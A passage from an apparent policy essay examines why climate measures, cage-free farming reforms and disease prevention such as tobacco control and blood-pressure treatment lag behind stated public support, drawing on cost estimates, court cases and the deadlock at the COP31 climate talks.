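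In a 2023 reply, the political scientists Amanda Kennard and Keith Schnakenberg objected that theories of free-riding do not generally predict that countries will copy one another. In the earlier example of ten countries, none had a reason to respond when another started or stopped paying. A world of pure free-riders could therefore look just like the one Aklin and Mildenberger describe, with each government ignoring what the others do.

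A more informative test is whether countries do more than their own interest requires. If the EU suffered a sixth of the $190 of damage from each tonne and cared only about itself, it would price carbon at about $32. The price in its carbon market has mostly stayed above €50 since mid-2021. The market covers less than half of the EU's emissions, and cutting them also brings cleaner air, but a price this high is still hard to reconcile with pure self-interest. Free-riding would predict the much lower average price worldwide, but so would polluting industries usually winning at home. Aklin and Mildenberger themselves stress that the two explanations often predict the same behaviour.

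The two obstacles can also reinforce each other. A steelmaker that pays for carbon can lose orders to a foreign rival that does not, so other countries' inaction strengthens its case against the policy. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would limit American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries. For years the EU gave free emission permits to industries exposed to foreign competition, and it now charges importers of steel, cement and some other goods for the carbon emitted in making them. Exporters can deduct any carbon price they have paid at home, which gives their governments a reason to introduce one and keep the revenue. Some of the new carbon prices may therefore be a response to the EU's policy.

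### Deadlock at COP31

The UN climate talks work by consensus, so a few governments can block a decision that most others want. COP31, the 2026 summit in Antalya, Turkey, ended without its main political agreement after almost 50 hours of overtime. According to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026), the central dispute was whether to repeat a promise from COP28 in 2023 to move away from fossil fuels. The last draft of the "Antalya pact" did not mention fossil fuels but kept references to carbon capture, which critics feared would justify continued production.

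The EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the pact in the final hours, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Accounts differ on who was to blame. The European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) reports that a small group of countries blocked any language on fossil fuels, and a larger group refused a text without it. Chatterjee and Kung's *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026) blames the EU for threatening to walk out when many developing countries were willing to accept the pact, despite its weakness on climate finance. Both accounts can be true, because either side could have saved the agreement by giving way.

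Unlike a free-rider, which wants other countries to burn less fuel, a country that depends on oil exports wants them to keep burning it. It would lose from a successful agreement even if every country complied. At earlier summits, Saudi Arabia and other exporters led the resistance to language on fossil fuels. Better monitoring of who cuts emissions, the usual remedy for free-riding, would not end their opposition. The dispute about money looks more like free-riding, since each rich country would prefer the others to pay. At COP30, governments promised to triple finance for adapting to climate change by 2035, but in Antalya they could not agree on the baseline for measuring the increase.

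Outside the formal talks, around 80 countries backed a target of getting 35 per cent of the world's final energy use from electricity by 2035, up from about a fifth today. The target did not require consensus, so opponents could not block it, but it is not binding on the countries that backed it.

### Organised opposition at home

*Short Circuiting Policy*, a 2020 book by the political scientist Leah Stokes, traces how opponents weakened clean energy laws in several US states. American electric utilities often have a local monopoly, and regulators let them earn a return on the money they invest. A utility allowed to earn 10 per cent a year on $1 billion invested in a coal plant stands to lose $100 million a year if the plant closes early and regulators stop allowing the return. Utilities also sell less electricity to customers with rooftop solar panels.

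Stokes argues that such companies let clean energy laws pass because nobody can predict a complicated law's effects very well when legislators vote on it, a condition she calls the "fog of enactment". Companies that underestimated a law fight it once they see what it costs them. They may lobby legislators and regulators, go to court, fund candidates or try to turn the public against it.

Ohio's legislature voted almost unanimously in 2008 to require utilities to get 12.5 per cent of their electricity from renewable sources by 2025. It froze the requirement in 2014, and in 2019 it cut the target to 8.5 per cent while making customers subsidise nuclear and coal plants. The utility FirstEnergy later admitted to funnelling about $60 million to a political group controlled by the speaker of the state's House of Representatives, who received a 20-year prison sentence. Most lobbying is legal and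 leaves less of a record, so the Ohio case may be an unusually clear example of what happens elsewhere in milder forms.

A 1999 Texas law required 2,000 megawatts of new renewable capacity within ten years. Developers met the target early, and the wind industry and the landowners who leased it their fields became a lobby. A clean energy law can therefore survive if enough people benefit from it before its opponents organise.

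Stokes chose a few revealing states to study, so her book cannot show how often opponents succeed. Defeating a law also does not always stop the technology it was meant to promote. Kansas made its renewable energy requirement voluntary in 2015, but wind power was cheap there and made up nearly half of the state's electricity generation by 2022. Such opposition probably does the most damage while a technology still depends on government support.

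Elections sometimes work against the oil and gas industry. *The Conditionality of Political Short-Termism* (Ogami, 2024) summarises research showing that US House members who receive large oil and gas contributions are more likely to vote against environmental bills for most of their term, but tend to support them shortly before an election. Evidence from other countries is mixed, and Ogami also cites findings that democracies pass fewer climate laws in election years.

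### Protection from voters and bargains with industry

Fuel taxes impose a visible cost on most adults, so they are a good test of Alan Jacobs's claim that governments invest in the future when they feel safe from losing elections. According to Ogami, the political scientist Jared Finnegan found that rich democracies with less electoral competition had higher petrol taxes.

Electoral rules affect how many seats a government loses by annoying drivers. Under proportional representation, a party that loses 3 per cent of the national vote loses about 3 per cent of the seats, or 6 in a parliament of 200. Where each district elects only the candidate with the most votes, a small shift in votes can change the result in many close districts at once. Under an old rule of thumb for two-party contests, a party whose vote fell from 51 to 48 per cent would lose about 18 of the 200 seats. Finnegan argues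 that proportional systems therefore make it easier for governments to impose costs on consumers.

Electoral rules cannot fully explain why fuel taxes differ between countries. The United States elects its House by district, and its federal petrol tax has been 18.4 cents a gallon (about 5 cents a litre) since 1993. The EU, where most countries use proportional systems, requires a tax of at least 36 euro cents a litre. But Britain also votes by district and charges more than 50 pence a litre. European governments mostly introduced these taxes to raise revenue, so a high tax does not prove that a government was thinking about the climate.

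A government with little fear of losing an election still has to deal with producers. According to Ogami, Finnegan also found more climate policy investment in countries where the state routinely negotiates with business groups and unions. These negotiations allow a government to compensate those who lose from a policy and give firms time to adjust. Germany's 2020 law to end coal power by 2038 came with up to €40 billion for mining regions and more than €4 billion for plant operators. Compensation helped get the law passed, but the government also had to accept a late end date.

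### Why solar power spread faster than everything around it

Solar panels are mass-produced, and one owner can install a few on a roof or a million in a desert without waiting for anyone else to change. Manufacturers learn from each round of production, which lowers prices and raises sales, leading to more production. By 2025, the world was adding more than 500 gigawatts of solar capacity a year, close to two-thirds of it in China, according to IRENA's *Renewable power generation costs 2025*.

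Existing coal plants can stay open even when new solar power is cheaper than new coal power, because their owners have already paid for them and compare only their running costs with the full cost of a replacement. If fuel and maintenance come to $30 per MWh, a plant remains cheaper than new solar power at $44. If the plant emits a tonne of carbon dioxide per MWh, a carbon price of more than $14 a tonne would make solar cheaper, but over two-thirds of the world's emissions face no direct carbon price. Many coal plants in Asia are less than 20 years old, and some have long contracts that pay them whether or not anyone needs their power.

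Borrowing costs are another obstacle, because nearly all the cost of solar power comes at the start. For a plant that costs $700 per kilowatt of capacity, lasts 25 years and produces 1.5 MWh a year per kilowatt, repaying the construction cost adds about $30 to the cost of each MWh at 4 per cent interest and $60 at 12 per cent. Lenders charge the higher rates mostly in poorer countries, many of which have the best sunshine. Dardour and colleagues identify the cost of capital, rather than technology, as the binding constraint in many markets.

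Grids are slow to expand for political as well as technical reasons. A power line may cross hundreds of properties and several jurisdictions, and any owner or government along the route can delay it, while most of the benefits go to distant customers. The need for lines and storage also grows as solar power spreads, because all the panels in a region produce most at about the same time of day. Batteries can store some of that electricity for the evening, and their installed cost has fallen by about 95 per cent since 2010, but they do little to store summer electricity for winter.

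Replacing fossil fuels in heating depends on millions of separate decisions. Most households replace a boiler only when it breaks, and a landlord has little reason to pay for a heat pump that lowers the tenant's bill. Heat pumps also don't always lower bills. A heat pump typically delivers three units of heat for each unit of electricity, while a gas boiler delivers about 0.9 for each unit of gas, so the heat pump is cheaper to run only if electricity costs less than about 3.3 times as much as gas. In Britain in 2025, electricity cost about four times as much, partly because the government funded climate and social programmes through charges on electricity bills. Moving those charges to gas would make heat pumps cheaper to run but would also raise bills for the large majority of households that still heat with gas.

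## Why do farming practices lag behind stated concern for animals?

Farm animals can't vote, shop or sue, so their treatment depends on what people do on their behalf. The same is true of future generations, but caged hens suffer now, so distance in time cannot explain the delay in reform. Nobody has to estimate the probability of the harm or discount it over fifty years, and farmers already know how to keep hens without cages. Perhaps most people want reform but something prevents them from getting it, or perhaps they care less about farm animals than they say.

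### What people say, how they vote and what they buy

In a 2023 Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, 84 per cent of Europeans said farm animals should have better protection, and 60 per cent said they would pay more for it. In a 2017 poll by the Sentience Institute, an American advocacy research group, 49 per cent of US adults supported banning factory farming. People can give such answers without much thought. In 2024, however, 85 per cent of voters in Sonoma County, California, rejected a measure to close the county's largest animal farms.

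Narrower measures do much better. Since 2002, voters have approved all five statewide proposals to restrict cages and crates, two in California and one each in Florida, Arizona and Massachusetts, with 55 to 78 per cent of the vote. California's Proposition 12 won 63 per cent in 2018, or more than 7.5 million votes, according to Humane World for Animals' *In win for animals, the Save Our Bacon Act is excluded*.

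While shoppers could still choose eggs from caged hens, they were much less keen on cage-free eggs than voters were, a difference economists call the vote-buy gap. Specialty eggs made up only 3.8 per cent of the US market in early 2010, just over a year after California first voted against cages (Bovay and Sumner 2013). In California, cage-free eggs accounted for 14 per cent of consumption in retail data cited by NC State (2023).

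The two percentages describe different groups. About 12 million people voted on Proposition 12, while California has 40 million residents, so the yes votes came from about a fifth of the population. Shoppers also cannot choose how hens live when they buy mayonnaise or a restaurant omelette. But the gap is too large and too common for these differences to explain it fully. *I Will Give You My Vote but Not My Money* (2019), by the agricultural economists Bailey Norwood, Glynn Tonsor and Jayson Lusk, compares private action, such as buying cage-free eggs, with public action, such as voting for a ban. As its title suggests, people can support a rule while declining to pay for the same thing in a shop.

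People who vote to ban eggs from caged hens but keep buying them need not be hypocrites. *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap* (Vukina, Oh and Moschini, 2025) treats buying as a decision about a private good and voting as a decision about a public one. An American eats about 270 eggs a year, roughly what one hen lays, so someone who switches to cage-free eggs gets about one hen out of a cage. Suppose the switch costs $9 a year, and a Californian would pay $1 to free one hen and $20 to free 40 million. It makes sense for them to keep buying the cheaper eggs and vote for the ban, because the ban frees 40 million hens for the same $9. This is ordinary free-riding, except that the shared benefit is relief that the hens are better off.

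People may also vote for hen welfare without caring much about it. One vote almost never decides a referendum, so a voter can express sympathy for hens without expecting to pay more for eggs as a result. Someone content to keep eating eggs from caged hens might still vote yes, just as they might tell a pollster that they care about hens.

Experiments with real money suggest that people's concern for animals is at least partly sincere. Modern Farmer's *Voting One Way, Eating Another* (2013) describes tests in which Lusk and Norwood had people pay for meat and eggs from better-treated animals. Most were willing to pay extra, sometimes much more than such products usually cost. But the money came from the researchers, and the participants had been thinking about animal welfare, which few people do in a supermarket. Norwood compared them to people who sincerely want to lose weight but don't go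 to the gym.

### What cage-free eggs cost

Arizona's Department of Agriculture estimated that a cage-free rule would add up to 39 cents to the wholesale price of a dozen eggs, or about 3 cents an egg, as KJZZ's *Arizona judge rules against cage-free requirements for egg producers* (2026) reports. A leaked European Commission draft gives a much lower estimate of 0.3 euro cents an egg, a third of which comes from ending the killing of male chicks, according to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages*. The table applies each estimate to 270 eggs per person and a household of 2.5 people. It also includes the premium that American shoppers paid for cage-free white eggs in an older supermarket study that Bovay and Sumner cite.

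| Estimate | Per egg | Per person per year | Per household per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, upper wholesale estimate | 3.25 cents | $8.78 | $22 |
| US supermarket premium, about 2010 | 8.3 cents | $22.50 | $56 |
| EU leaked draft, production cost | 0.3 euro cents | €0.81 | €2 |

The supermarket premium probably overstates the cost of a ban, because shops can charge more to the minority of customers who seek out special eggs. The EU figure is low partly because European farmers have already given up the barest cages. Since 2012 each caged hen in the EU has had at least 750 square centimetres, with a nest, litter and a perch, while KJZZ mentions American cages of 67 square inches, or about 430 square centimetres. The EU figure may also be an average over all eggs, most of which already come from cage-free hens.

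A commercial hen lays 266 eggs a year on average, according to G4Food's *Eliminarea cuștilor pentru găini*, so at the Arizona figure of about 3.25 cents an egg, keeping one out of a cage costs about $8.65 a year. Because the harm is certain and immediate, the test for neglect is simply whether a year outside a cage is worth more than $8.65 per hen. If it is, the reform is justified.

In the EU, the cheapest cage-free system is a closed shed with up to nine hens per square metre. During a debate on Arizona's rules, a lobbyist for the state's Farm Bureau argued that stress indicators were much the same in caged and cage-free hens. But the EU's food safety authority considers cages worse for hens, according to Delo's *Komisar Várhelyi*. Cage-free hens can walk, flap their wings and dust-bathe, but they can also injure one another more easily in a large flock. Research can help determine how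 much they gain overall, but not how much that gain is worth in dollars.

### The EU's promise to end cages

In 2018, the charity Compassion in World Farming and more than 170 other organisations launched "End the Cage Age", a European citizens' initiative. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, must consider any such initiative that gathers a million signatures and reaches a national minimum in at least seven member states. The organisers collected about 1.4 million signatures and reached the national minimum in 18 countries. They wanted to phase out cages by 2027 for hens, sows, calves, rabbits, ducks and other farm animals, with financial help for farmers and equal standards for imports.

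The European Parliament backed the initiative by 558 votes to 37 in June 2021. On 30 June, the Commission promised to propose a ban by the end of 2023, though it left the conditions open until it had scientific advice and an assessment of the costs. It missed that deadline. The Greek newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the Commission dropped the plan in September 2023, while its president, Ursula von der Leyen, was campaigning for another term. A draft assessment had estimated that farming costs would rise by about 15 per cent.

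The organisers asked for a new timetable that November. The Commission replied in February 2024 that it still intended to act but needed more preparation and consultation, especially with farmers, and it gave no date. The organisers sued and won on 25 November 2026, according to the General Court of the European Union's *European citizens' initiative 'End the Cage Age'* (2026). The court ruled that as long as the Commission intends to act, it must publish a new timetable.

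The victory was limited. The court set no deadline for the Commission to propose a law, and UA.News' *EU court finds Commission inactive on cage ban* notes that the Commission could end its duty by formally withdrawing its promise. The Commission has told Compassion in World Farming that it won't do this. The court also refused the organisers access to the Commission's file, which might have shown how much farm lobbying contributed to the delay.

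In July 2026 the Commission took up the issue again, announcing that by the end of the year it would propose phasing out cages for hens, and that by mid-2027 it would propose the same for sows. It has given no clear dates for the other animals. FarmingUK reports that the Commission plans to publish the hen proposal on 9 December. The leaked draft would require new and refurbished buildings to be cage-free within a year of the law taking effect, while existing cage farms would have twelve years to convert. If the law takes effect in 2028, the last cages could remain until 2040, 22 years after the campaign began.

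About 135 million hens, 34.5 per cent of the EU flock, still lived in cages in 2025. If that number fell steadily to zero over twelve years, hens would spend a combined 810 million years in cages, twice as many as with a six-year transition. Some farmers need time to pay off equipment they bought to comply with the 2012 rules, but by 2040 even those cages would be 28 years old. Parliament and the member states must also approve the law, and they could lengthen the transition. Delo reports that Slovenia's government is already preparing to postpone its own 2029 ban on caged hens by several years.

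### Proposition 12 and the fight over state laws

Proposition 12 sets minimum space for hens, breeding pigs and veal calves. It also bans the sale in California of eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in less space, wherever the farm is. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers who had no vote on the law have to do much of the work of converting to meet it.

The National Pork Producers Council argued that a California law in effect regulated farms across the country. The US Supreme Court rejected its challenge in 2023. All nine justices agreed that a state law does not violate the Constitution merely because it affects business elsewhere, as long as it does not favour local producers, but they split five to four on the outcome. The dissenters would have let the industry try to prove that the law burdened trade between states too heavily for the benefit it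 brought.

Opponents have since turned to Congress and the courts. The House of Representatives passed a farm bill in April 2026 that would stop states from applying such standards to products from elsewhere, but the Senate Agriculture Committee's version leaves this out (IBTimes UK, *'I Could Lose My Market'*, 2026). The federal government has sued California and Michigan over their egg laws. A judge let the California case continue in October but allowed the state to appeal first (Atkins, *9th Circ. Invited To Take A Crack At Feds' Calif. Egg Law*, 2026). Another judge dismissed the Michigan case.

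By then, Michigan's egg producers supported the law. They had spent millions of dollars converting their barns before the ban on caged eggs began at the end of 2024, and their trade association welcomed the dismissal, according to Michigan Public's *Federal lawsuit against Michigan's cage-free egg law thrown out by judge* (2026). The Missouri hog farmer Joe Maxwell, who earns about 5 per cent more for pigs sold in California, also opposes the House bill. Like the Texan wind industry, these farmers now have a financial interest in keeping the rules.

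In 2021, campaigners in Arizona threatened a ballot measure to require cage-free housing by 2023, and the state's largest egg producer agreed to support a bill with the same rule but a later deadline. The bill failed, so the Department of Agriculture issued the rule itself. A judge struck it down in November 2026 because the legislature had never specifically authorised the department to ban caged eggs. The restaurant owner who brought the case put his extra cost at $3,380 for the 104,040 eggs he had bought in a year, or 3.2 cents an egg.

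### Company pledges

Campaigners have also gone directly to supermarkets, hotels and food manufacturers. *The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Animal Welfare Standards* (Mendez and Peacock, 2023) describes how hundreds of companies have promised to use only cage-free eggs, many of them after public pressure campaigns. Like a law, a pledge avoids the vote-buy gap because the company makes one decision for all its customers and spreads the cost among them. A well-known brand also has a lot to lose from bad publicity, so a small group of activists can put real pressure on it even if most of its customers never think about hens.

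Companies have met about nine in ten of the cage-free pledges with deadlines up to 2024, according to the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of groups that campaign for such pledges. The coalition has an interest in the result, and its figure counts a small café chain the same as a giant retailer. Many of the largest American pledges had deadlines of 2025 or later, and the grocers Walmart and Kroger both backed away from their original targets. Still, the share of US hens living cage-free rose from less than a tenth in 2015 to more than two-fifths in 2025. State laws also contributed to the rise, and their effect is hard to separate from that of the pledges.

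### Meat alternatives

Cage-free housing changes how farmers treat animals, while meat alternatives could remove the need to farm many of them, but these alternatives are a much less proven solution. Plant-based products make up only about 1 per cent of US retail meat sales, and their sales have fallen since the early 2020s. Many people who try them don't buy them again because of taste or price.

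Cultivated meat, grown from animal cells, has barely reached the market. US regulators first approved the sale of cultivated chicken in 2023, and two restaurants briefly served it. In November 2025, one company sold meatballs made of plant protein and cultivated pork fat for a single day, at $13.99 for eight (Opeyemi, *Lab-Grown Meat Is Hitting Grocery Shelves*). By April 2026, nobody was producing cultivated meat for sale in the United States (Ojo, *8 States Now Ban Lab-Grown Meat*).

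Eight states have restricted or banned cultivated meat. Florida and Alabama were first, in 2024, and South Dakota's five-year moratorium began in July 2026. A federal appeals court upheld Florida's ban in autumn 2026, according to Protein Report's *Florida cell-cultured meat ban survives federal preemption challenge* (2026). Americans can buy almost no cultivated meat today, so the bans cannot explain why they don't eat it. But the bans could delay its arrival in stores by discouraging investors, and they protect an established industry before it faces real competition. Some ranchers have spoken out against the bans, according to Scott-Reid's *Lab-Grown Meat Bans Are Spreading* (2025).

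Nobody has shown that cultivated meat can compete with ordinary meat on price, so there is not yet a measurable gap between how much it could be used and how much it is. Governments that care about farm animals could fund research to make it cheaper, as Germany and Japan did for solar panels. Banning cultivated meat discourages that research.

### Price, livelihoods and imports

An extra $22 a year is little for most households, but poor families spend a larger share of their income on food, and eggs are one of the cheapest sources of protein. Pork is a harder case, because economists at the US Department of Agriculture found that the prices of the cuts covered by Proposition 12 rose by about 20 per cent in California. Sales bans can also make shortages worse. Bird flu was the main cause of the very high American egg prices in early 2025, but a state that allows only cage-free eggs has fewer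 farms to buy from when an outbreak kills millions of hens.

Farmers face a more concentrated cost. A family that borrowed to buy cages may have to borrow again before it has repaid the first loan. Governments could pay for much of this. At the Commission's estimate of 0.3 cents an egg, converting all the caged hens in the EU would cost about €110 million a year, or about €310 million if that estimate is an average over every egg that European hens lay. Either sum is less than 1 per cent of the roughly €55 billion the EU spends each year on farm support. Compensation for hens would therefore be affordable even if actual costs were several times higher, though converting pig farms would cost more.

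The objection about imports is stronger. If the EU banned cages at home but kept buying egg powder from countries that allow them, some production would move abroad. European farmers would lose business without any benefit to the hens. European egg labels generally cover only eggs in their shells, so they would not help shoppers avoid imported eggs in pasta or biscuits. The leaked draft includes comparable standards for imported poultry products, which would solve most of this problem if they remain after negotiations and trading partners accept them.

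### An adoption gap or a disagreement?

Californians approved their first measure against cages with 63 per cent of the vote in 2008. The state applied the new rules to all eggs sold there in 2015, and prices rose. Three years later, the stricter Proposition 12 won by almost the same margin. If Californians had voted for cage-free eggs only because they expected someone else to pay, their support should have fallen once they paid more themselves. Many voters may not have connected the price with the law, so this is not conclusive, but it fits an adoption gap better than a disagreement about values.

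Proposals that go beyond cages have fared much worse. Sonoma County rejected one, and in 2022, 63 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to end factory farming, three decades after their country banned battery cages. Voters there heard the same warnings about prices and imports. Most people in these places seem to think that hens deserve more space, but not that people should pay much more for meat or give it up. This isn't neglect by most voters' own values, though someone who thinks a pig's suffering matters almost as much as a person's will see it as an enormous moral failure.

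Better evidence would come from asking people to choose when they know the price. Faunalytics' *Are Consumers Willing To Give Up Animal Welfare Regulations?* describes a survey of this kind, in which researchers told residents of California, Massachusetts and Nevada that their state allowed only cage-free eggs and asked how much money they would have to save before they would vote to repeal the rule. If most people named less than the few dollars a year that the rule costs them, the laws would depend on voters not knowing the price. If most wanted far more, or refused at any price, low sales of cage-free eggs would be a poor measure of what people value. A real repeal vote, with the yearly cost per household printed on the ballot, would be a stronger test than any survey.

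A supermarket chain could also run a trial in which it offered to stop selling caged eggs in a town if enough customers agreed to pay the higher price. Shoppers who won't buy cage-free eggs on their own but accept this offer are held back by free-riding. Those who reject both, and who know how caged hens live, don't think keeping the hens out of cages is worth $9 a year.

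## Why are effective ways of preventing disease underused?

Nearly everyone wants to avoid a stroke or lung cancer, while people disagree about how much a hen's comfort matters. Disagreement about values should therefore matter less for disease prevention than for farm animal welfare. Most of the people who pay for prevention also stand to benefit from it, and doctors have known about some of the best measures for decades.

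### What counts as prevention spending

Members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, spent an average of 3 per cent of their health budgets on prevention in 2023, according to the OECD's *Health at a Glance 2025*. This is the most widely used figure. The share had reached 6 per cent in 2021, mostly because of emergency spending on COVID-19. In the European Union, the average was 3.3 per cent in 2024, up from 2.93 per cent in 2015, according to the Cypriot news site Philenews, which drew on *Health at a Glance: Europe 2026*. The Netherlands spent 4.83 per cent and Romania 1.14 per cent.

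These figures leave out a lot of prevention. The OECD counts only spending whose main purpose is to avoid disease or detect it early, such as vaccination, screening and information campaigns, according to Healthcare Business International's *Which countries are spending the most on preventive care?*. Pills for high blood pressure count as medical goods, although people take them to prevent strokes. If a doctor advises a patient to quit smoking during a visit about a sore knee, the visit will probably count as an ordinary consultation. Sewers, seat belts and clean-air rules fall outside health spending, as do cigarette taxes, which raise revenue.

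Spending a low share of the health budget on prevention does not prove neglect. Poorer countries tend to devote a larger share of their health spending to prevention than richer ones, because spending on treatment grows faster as countries get richer (Picci, 2025, *The hidden fragility of preventive health spending*). When a country starts paying for heart surgery, prevention's share of its spending will fall even if it vaccinates as many children as before.

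Jacques and Noël (2022), in *Austerity Reduces Public Health Investment*, found that when governments in 25 OECD countries reduced their deficits between 1970 and 2018, spending on prevention tended to fall, both in absolute terms and relative to treatment. Left-wing governments spent no more on prevention than right-wing ones. Jacques and Noël call prevention a "quiet" policy, meaning that few voters notice it and no powerful group depends on it, whereas hospitals have patients, doctors and suppliers to defend them.

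They also found that national health services spent more on prevention than systems based on social insurance. One possible reason is that a national service will still be paying for the same patients in thirty years, while an insurer may lose them to a competitor. But the two kinds of system differ in many other ways.

### Tobacco: from the first studies to the treaty

In 1950, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill studied lung cancer patients in British hospitals alongside patients who had other diseases. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men with other diseases. Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham published similar results in the United States the same year. Neither study could rule out that some other difference between smokers and non-smokers caused the cancer, so it was reasonable to wait for better evidence. Doll and Hill then followed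 a large group of British doctors, and by 1954 they had shown that deaths from lung cancer rose with the amount a doctor smoked.

Much of the delay after that is harder to excuse. In January 1954, American tobacco companies published a statement in more than 400 newspapers that questioned the evidence and promised to fund research. They kept casting doubt on the evidence for decades, as fossil fuel companies later did with climate change. In 2006, a US federal judge ruled that the tobacco companies had conspired to deceive the public. Governments also had reasons to hesitate. In Britain, most men smoked, and tobacco duty supplied more than a tenth of government revenue. Britain's Royal College of Physicians called for action in 1962, and the US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer.

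The industry then influenced the laws. Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packets from 1966, but the same law stopped states from requiring a stronger one. A ban on cigarette advertisements on American television and radio took effect in 1971, partly because the companies had come to accept it. Until then, broadcasters that carried these advertisements had to give free airtime to anti-smoking messages, which largely disappeared once the advertisements stopped.

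Smoking bans had to wait for evidence that smoking harmed other people, because until then opponents could defend it as a personal choice. In 1981, the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama reported that non-smoking women married to heavy smokers had more lung cancer than those married to non-smokers, which suggested that smoking in a bar endangered the staff. Even so, no country banned smoking in nearly all indoor workplaces, including pubs, until Ireland did in 2004.

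The personal-choice argument also doesn't account for addiction. Most American smokers say they want to quit, and a smoker who plans every week to stop the next week is putting it off, much as the council kept postponing its flood barrier. The economists Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan found in 2005 that higher cigarette taxes seemed to increase happiness among people who were likely to smoke. If so, a tax can help smokers do what they want, although it also takes money from those who keep smoking.

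The World Health Organization adopted a tobacco treaty, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, in 2003, more than half a century after the first studies of smoking's harms. The treaty took effect in 2005 and now has 183 parties. They promise to restrict advertising, put large warnings on packets and protect health policy from the industry's influence, but the treaty contains no penalties if they don't. The United States signed it in 2004 but has never ratified it. Free-riding explains little of the delay. Smuggling and advertising cross borders, but a country that taxes cigarettes still keeps most of the health benefit.

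### Tobacco taxes and sales laws in 2026

Taxes are among the most effective measures against smoking, and unlike most preventive measures, they raise money for the government from the first year. In rich countries, a 10 per cent rise in price reduces cigarette sales by about 4 per cent. Suppose a packet costs $5, of which $3 is tax, and the government adds another dollar of tax. The price rises by 20 per cent and sales fall by about 8 per cent. For every 100 packets previously sold, tax revenue rises from $300 to about $368, because the government now collects $4 on each of 92 packets.

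Even a finance ministry focused on the short run therefore has reason to support high cigarette taxes. Yet only about 40 countries meet WHO's recommendation that tax make up at least 75 per cent of the retail price. The US federal tax has been $1.01 a packet since 2009, so inflation has steadily reduced its value. Manufacturers warn that higher taxes encourage smuggling and hurt poor smokers. Both concerns have some basis, but governments can police smuggling, and poor smokers tend to cut down more than richer ones when prices rise.

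A few countries have gone further in restricting tobacco sales. The United States raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 in 2019. Since November 2025, the Maldives has banned sales to anyone born in 2007 or later, so the minimum age rises every year. Britain's Tobacco and Vapes Bill, introduced in 2024, sets a similar rule, starting in 2027, for people born in 2009 or later. New Zealand passed such a law in 2022, but a new government repealed it in 2024, before the ban on sales began. The new government's finance minister said the tobacco revenue would help pay for tax cuts.

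Organised opposition delayed tobacco control for decades but did not prevent it. Daily smoking among adults in OECD countries fell from 25.7 per cent in 2000 to 18.4 per cent in 2015. In *How much do OECD countries spend on prevention?*, Gmeinder, Morgan and Mueller (2017) attribute much of the fall to taxes, advertising bans, smoking bans, public campaigns and help with quitting. The rate has since dropped to 15 per cent, according to the *Executive summary* of the OECD's 2025 report.

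### High blood pressure: a cheap drug with no enemies

Industry opposition does not seem to be the main reason for adoption gaps, because treatment for high blood pressure has spread slowly even though nobody lobbies against it. The first convincing trial, published by the US Veterans Administration in 1967, gave drugs or a placebo to 143 men with severely raised blood pressure. Of those on the placebo, 27 had a serious complication, compared with 2 of those on the drugs. The patents on most of the standard drugs expired long ago, and a year's supply of one of them, amlodipine, can cost a health system less than $10.

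Yet of the 1.4 billion people with high blood pressure in 2024, just over one in five had it under control, according to WHO's *Uncontrolled high blood pressure puts over a billion people at risk* (2025). WHO's 2025 fact sheet on the condition indicates at which stage of care the others drop out.

| Stage | People (millions) | Share of everyone with the condition | Lost since the previous stage (millions) |
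|---|---|---|---|
| Have high blood pressure | 1,400 | 100% | |
| Know they have it | 800 | 57% | 600 |
| Receive treatment | 630 | 45% | 170 |
| Have it under control | 320 | 23% | 310 |

Health systems miss more people with high blood pressure before diagnosis than at any later stage. The condition usually has no symptoms, so people find out only if someone measures their blood pressure. Fewer people are missed at the next stage, treatment, but the number depends heavily on where they live. Only 28 per cent of low-income countries told WHO that pharmacies or clinics generally stock all the blood pressure medicines WHO recommends. MLO's *Many patients don't manage their hypertension, WHO says* (2025) also lists cost, unreliable supply chains, and shortages of staff and measuring devices among the obstacles.

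The 310 million people who are treated but whose condition remains uncontrolled are the most surprising group, because they have already been diagnosed. Many need two drugs but get one, or stay on a low dose because nobody checks whether it works. Others stop taking their pills, which can cause swollen ankles or dizziness and cannot make them feel better, because the condition has no symptoms.

Most patients who take blood pressure drugs will never see a benefit, even if they never miss a pill. Dena Ettehad and colleagues pooled 123 trials in 2016 and found that lowering systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) by 10 points prevents about a fifth of heart attacks, strokes and similar events. For someone with a 10 per cent chance of such an event over ten years, treatment reduces the chance to 8 per cent. Fifty such people have to take the drug for ten years to prevent one event,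 and nobody can tell which of them benefited. Levees are hard to value for the same reason, because voters don't see the damage they prevent.

Of the 1.4 billion people with high blood pressure, 320 million have it under control. Improving diagnosis, treatment or control alone would not raise that number to half. It would rise to 560 million if everyone with the condition were diagnosed and the same share of diagnosed people had it controlled as now, to about 406 million if everyone already diagnosed were treated, and to 630 million if everyone already on treatment had it controlled. The gap may therefore result from several ordinary obstacles in sequence rather than a single binding one. WHO (2025) estimates that controlling blood pressure in half of the people with the condition would prevent 76 million deaths by 2050.

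Health systems that worked on the whole sequence have made large gains. Kaiser Permanente, an American insurer that runs its own hospitals, increased the share of its Northern California patients with high blood pressure who had it under control from 44 per cent in 2001 to 80 per cent in 2009. It kept a register of patients, told clinics how their results compared, used pills that combine two drugs, and had medical assistants do free follow-up checks. Kaiser had money and insured patients, but poorer places have improved too. In some regions of Bangladesh, the control rate rose from 15 to 56 per cent between 2019 and 2025.

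A preventive treatment that no one opposes may also have no one promoting it. A company that advertised a generic blood-pressure drug would pay for the whole campaign, but patients could buy a rival's identical pill.

### Does research take 17 years to reach patients?

Writers on slow progress in medicine often say that research takes 17 years to reach practice. The usual source is a chapter that Andrew Balas and Suzanne Boren published in 2000. They added up typical delays from earlier studies and got 16.7 years: about half a year to submit a finding, 0.6 years to publish it, 0.3 years to enter it in databases, at least 6 years for it to reach reviews and textbooks, and another 9.3 years for doctors to adopt it.

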